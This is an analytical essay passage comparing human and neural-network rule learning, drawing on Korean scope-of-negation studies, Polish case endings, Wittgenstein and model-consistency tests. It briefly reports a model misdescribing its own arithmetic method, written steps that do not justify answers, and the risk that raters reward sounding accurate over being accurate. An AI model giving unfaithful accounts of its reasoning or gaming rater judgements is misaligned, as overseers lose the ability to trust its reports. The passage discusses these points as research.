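They also examined the Llama model with a probe, a simple program trained to read a quantity from the model's activations. The probe recovered the last digit of one number 87 per cent of the time and of the other 98 per cent, but it recovered the last digit of their sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Extra training on numerical features raised that figure to 84.8 per cent, but the model still got almost none of the longest sums right.

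These results are less relevant to the contrast than they seem, because an engineer who noticed the failure could correct the model with longer sums, as a teacher would. Barman and colleagues also concede that longer numbers test the ability to represent a long numeral as well as the ability to add. The models had to write the answer directly, and training on intermediate steps or access to tools might help them add longer numbers. The largest model in these fine-tuning tests had seven billion weights, far fewer than the most capable models have.

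### A point of grammar that Korean speech leaves open

If a community fixes its members' rules by correcting them, fluent speakers of one language should all end up with the same rules. Korean can be used to test this. If Cookie Monster eats two of three cookies, English speakers would agree that "Cookie Monster didn't eat every cookie". Some Korean speakers accept the Korean counterpart of this sentence in the same situation, but others reject it because for them it means he ate none.

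Han, Lidz and Musolino (2013), in *Grammar Selection in the Absence of Evidence*, trace the difference to the verb's position in the sentence structure. The Korean negative word attaches to the verb. If the verb moves above the object, the negation covers "every cookie" and the sentence means "not every". If the verb stays below the object, the sentence means "none". But the Korean verb comes at the end either way, so a child hears the same words in the same order. These sentences resemble the English questions that fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule.

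A child could in principle learn the answer from the meaning. Lidz (2018) points out, however, that such sentences are extremely rare, and that someone who doesn't already know the grammar could hardly tell from the context which meaning a speaker intended.

In an experiment published in 2007, the same researchers had found that adults either nearly always accepted the "not every" meaning or nearly always rejected it. But each adult had judged only four test sentences in one sitting, so the first answer might have influenced the others. The researchers therefore tested 31 adults in March and retested 26 of them in April with new sentences. The adults watched scenes acted out with toys and decided whether a puppet had described them truthfully. Each session had 16 test sentences, half paired with scenes that fitted only the "not every" meaning.

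Korean has two kinds of negation, one before the verb and one after it. In March, the adults accepted the "not every" meaning 73 per cent of the time with one kind and 81 per cent with the other. In April, the figures were 77 and 81 per cent. Most individuals gave the same pattern of answers in both months.

A second experiment compared 22 children, aged four to five and a half, with the mothers of 21 of them. Acceptance rates were between 38 and 48 per cent, and people again tended to accept the meaning every time or never. Each child was highly consistent across the two kinds of negation, with answers for one accounting for 96 per cent of the variation in answers for the other. But a mother's answers did not predict her child's. When the researchers fitted lines to predict the child's acceptance rate from the mother's, the slopes lay between −0.06 and −0.01. A slope of 1 would have meant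 that the children's rates rose as much as their mothers'.

Han and colleagues conclude that a learner without evidence picks one grammar at random and keeps it. If so, a population of such learners looks much like Qin and colleagues' stable networks, most of which ended with one rule or the other.

The adults in the first experiment accepted the "not every" meaning about three quarters of the time, compared with less than half in the other groups. Han and colleagues attribute this to variation in the population. But if 46 per cent of Korean speakers accept this meaning, fewer than one in a thousand random samples of 31 speakers would include 24 or more who do. The researchers may have recruited a different kind of speaker, or the task may have affected the answers, since these adults also judged sentences about scenes that fitted the "none" meaning and the mothers didn't. If the task can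 change the answers that much, they are less direct evidence of a fixed grammar.

### Does the choice come from inside the learner?

In the popular article *Parents can help, but children take a DIY approach to learning language*, Lidz says that children use an innate language faculty to fill the gaps in what they hear. He also describes the study as small and the feature of Korean as obscure.

A version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016, and the psychologists Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd replied to it in *Endogenous or exogenous?* They accept that children often end up with a different grammar from their parents, but deny that this reveals an internal source of knowledge.

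Part of their objection is that correlations in samples this small are unreliable. With 21 pairs, the usual margin of error would allow a true correlation of about 0.4 between mother and child. The experiment is therefore evidence against close copying but can't exclude a moderate influence. Children also learn from friends, siblings and the media, and differences in memory, motivation or attention could affect what they learn or how they behave in the experiment.

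The other part concerns logic. If researchers found no correlation between parents' and children's IQs, they might well take that as evidence for outside influences. A learner who picks an option at random adds no information about how language works, so the choice can't show that such information was built in. Piantadosi and Kidd think the harder question is how children come to consider these two grammars at all. They say nobody knows of a psychological mechanism for learning the two options or a genetic one for building them in.

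Some of the disagreement is about the word "endogenous". CoLa Reading Group's *Thoughts on Han et al 2016 Piantadosi* (2017) observes that the Korean study uses it for anything internal to the child, which could include the results of earlier experience, whereas the reply takes it to mean genetically specified. According to the group, the researchers answered the reply by arguing that memory, attention and similar general abilities were not the source.

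The group also suggests that the experiment may have created the consistency it measured. Speakers could have had both grammars available until a test sentence forced them to choose one. They might then have repeated that choice to save effort and remembered it a month later, so that each answer made the same answer more likely the next time.

Another doubt is whether speakers differ in verb position at all. In the comments on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language (2016), a reader proposed that they might differ instead in where they interpret the object. A different grammar would then produce the same judgements. The reader also recalled a thesis on Hungarian that had found two unnoticed groups of speakers. Each group was consistent, and the two did not differ significantly in region, age or sex.

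Whichever account is right, ordinary correction hadn't brought these Korean speakers to a common rule. People can correct a difference only when it shows, and this one almost never does. The study can't show how much of the difference is due to chance, because no two children hear the same sentences, whereas researchers can give two networks identical examples and change only the seed.

### Native speakers with different rules

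In *Different speakers, different grammars*, Dąbrowska (2012) argues that native speakers differ in much more ordinary parts of grammar. She calls it a myth that all children in a community learn the same grammar, an assumption shared by linguists and psychologists of opposing schools. People's ability to understand each other doesn't prove that they share a grammar, because many second-language learners communicate very well with native speakers whose grammar they don't share.

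One of her examples is the Polish genitive, a form nouns take after "there is no" and in other contexts. Masculine nouns in this form end in *-a* or *-u*, and no reliable rule covers them all. Nearly all nouns for living things take *-a*. Nouns for small objects usually do too, but nouns for substances usually take *-u*.

Dąbrowska gave 26 adults invented nouns, such as *figon*, for unfamiliar objects and substances. Two consistently used *-a* for objects and *-u* for substances. The other 24 ignored this distinction and chose *-a* about 31 per cent of the time on average, roughly its share among real nouns for inanimate things. Individuals varied widely around that average. About half of the 24 strongly preferred *-u*, using *-a* for less than a fifth of the nouns, and a smaller group preferred *-a* just as strongly.

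She thinks some speakers had learned a single rule, "masculine nouns take *-a*", with many exceptions. She thinks others had learned to use *-a* for living things and *-u* for the rest, which leaves fewer exceptions. Speakers who memorise the exceptions will give familiar nouns the same endings under either rule. The difference appears only with a new noun, which has no established ending for anyone to insist on.

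The Polish dative, used after "thanks to", is different because it is almost completely regular, so an invented noun does have a correct form. Dąbrowska tested 36 adults with 8 to 20 years of full-time education. Their scores ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. The correlation between scores and years of education was 0.72, or 0.48 after she allowed for vocabulary.

Dąbrowska argues that the educated speakers didn't do better just because they were better at tests. Nearly everyone did very well on masculine and feminine nouns that resembled many real ones, so she concludes that they must have understood the task. In follow-up tests, the less educated speakers put real nouns into the dative without trouble and recognised the gender of the invented ones. The educated speakers were probably not reciting school grammar either, because when she questioned a group of educated adults, none could state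 the rules.

She suspects that reading explains the difference. Inanimate nouns make up 1.4 per cent of the datives in speech to children, 14 per cent in speech to adults and 62 per cent in written texts, so people who read more formal prose see the endings on a wider range of nouns. This is plausible, but a correlation in 36 people can't establish it, and education is correlated with many things besides reading.

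If she is right, the dative speakers resemble networks trained on different data more than networks with different seeds. Speakers with less varied experience did well on nouns similar to familiar ones and worse on others. Qin and colleagues' networks behaved similarly when trained on only a few sentence structures. With the genitive, speakers are more like networks with different seeds, since broadly similar experience seems to have led to different rules, though nobody measured what each speaker had heard.

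### What models take from human norms

The contrast also understates how much human correction reaches a network. People wrote most of the text on which language models train, and they mostly followed their communities' norms of grammar and usage. Teachers had corrected many of these writers, and editors had corrected some of the texts. A model that predicts such text well has to reproduce the results of that correction, even though nobody corrected the model itself.

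Later stages of training can include more direct corrections. People compare a model's answers or write better ones, and the developer trains the model on their judgements. "Taught" and "fitted" then describe the same procedure at different levels, because the rater in effect tells the model which answer is better, and gradient descent turns this judgement into changes to the weights.

Like a teacher's corrections, the raters' judgements cover a finite number of cases and fit more than one rule. If raters can't tell whether a model is accurate or only sounds accurate, it might learn to do either. A pupil can learn the wrong lesson from praise in the same way.

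Because people and networks share this difficulty, some philosophers look to Wittgenstein for help. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya propose using his work in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The philosopher Rémy Demichelis draws a more pessimistic lesson from Wittgenstein.

### Can people state their own rules?

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) argues that people can't state the rules by which they apply words. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes brought him a plucked rooster, which fit the definition. The definition also wrongly excludes a man who has lost his legs. Demichelis holds that the only rules for applying words are what Wittgenstein called language games, the shared activities in which people use words, and that no list of criteria captures what a speaker has learned.

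Demichelis thinks the same is true of neural networks that learn from examples. One such network labelled pictures of snowy landscapes as wolves, because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. He compares it to a linguist in a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", which could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture. In both cases, the examples alone don't determine what the label refers to. Demichelis concludes that the hope of fully explaining such systems is "undoubtedly in vain", and that we can have only partial interpretations.

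The comparison with the linguist leaves out the linguist's ability to test a guess by pointing at a rabbit's ears, saying "gavagai" and watching the reaction. In ordinary supervised training, the network gets only the pictures and labels that the engineers have chosen, and it has no way to get others, such as a photograph of a wolf on grass.

Demichelis's conclusion also combines two obstacles. There may be no complete rule for how people use the word "wolf". A network's weights do specify its behavioural rule completely, but not in a form people can follow. Researchers have come close to explaining how a network carries out a task that has a short rule, such as modular addition, so his pessimism is better justified for "wolf" than for "plus".

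He would probably reply that a full list of weights explains nothing. He cites a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an empire's cartographers make a map as large as the empire, and later generations find it useless. A useful explanation has to omit something. This is a good reason to expect explanations of networks to be partial, but it applies to every complicated subject and doesn't show how much of a network's rule must remain unexplained.

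If Demichelis is right about people, being unable to state a rule doesn't distinguish networks from them. Dąbrowska's educated speakers formed the dative correctly but couldn't say how. We trust one another's use of words anyway, largely because we can check it case by case and object when it's wrong.

### Who corrects, and for how long

Among people, anyone who knows a rule can correct anyone else, and must follow the same rule themselves. The three-year-olds who protested at the puppet Max had learned their game only minutes earlier. With a commercial model, the developer decides whose judgements count by choosing the raters, writing their instructions and selecting which complaints become training data. Thousands of users could object to the way a model uses a word without changing its weights.

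Correction does continue after release, but it works differently. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction becomes part of the conversation and may improve later answers in it. The weights stay the same, so the model still applies the original rule with the next user. Some systems store notes about a user, and a developer can train a new version on what went wrong. Retraining may take months and can change rules that nobody had complained about. Lu and colleagues' models, for example, refused fewer harmful requests after an update unrelated to safety.

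This is a real difference from a speaker whose neighbour corrects her on the spot, but it is smaller than the one Barman and colleagues draw between a living practice and a frozen benchmark. A benchmark is only one way people judge a model, and human correction also misses things. It never addressed the Korean speakers' disagreement about "every cookie", and it evidently left some Polish adults unsure of endings that their language requires.

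### Asking for reasons

A teacher can ask a pupil why 2 + 2 makes 4 and discover that the pupil is multiplying. A language model will also answer such a question, but its answer may not describe how it got the result. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, when it had actually used a different method.

Barman and colleagues tested how well models follow a rule they have written themselves. In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to give the general formula, $(a-b-c)d$, then apply it to a new problem with the same structure. Two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion weights, scored almost the same when they solved the new problems directly, at 90.2 and 91.6 per cent. When they had to use their own formulas, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 72.0 per cent and the larger model's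 to 86.9 per cent.

The larger model wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It then applied the formula correctly 181 times with ordinary numbers, but only 90 times with the hardest range of numbers.

In another test, the researchers supplied a step-by-step rule for addition and asked for every step. On 100 sums with five-digit numbers, the larger Qwen3 model gave 90 correct answers, but only 24 of them came with a correct sequence of steps. The written steps for the other 66 don't justify the answer, and a teacher would suspect that a pupil who wrote them had found the answer in some other way.

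These tests included no people, so they don't show that people would do better. People miscalculate and give reasons they thought of afterwards. Asking a person still has an advantage, even if she doesn't know how her brain produced the answer, because others can challenge her reason and hold her to it. Suppose a loan officer says she refused an applicant because his income was too low. A colleague can point to someone with a lower income whom she accepted. She then has to withdraw the reason, find a relevant difference between the two cases, or change her practice, and her colleagues can remind her of her response the next week.

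A model shown the second applicant may well admit the inconsistency and offer a better reason. But unless someone stores that admission or trains the model on it, the model will treat the next applicant as before. Developers could make models more consistent by rewarding answers that agree with the reasons the models state. That training would also use a finite set of examples, though, so a new run with another seed might learn to follow its stated reasons in different cases. For now, an applicant can hold the lender, but not the model, to a promise to decide future cases consistently.
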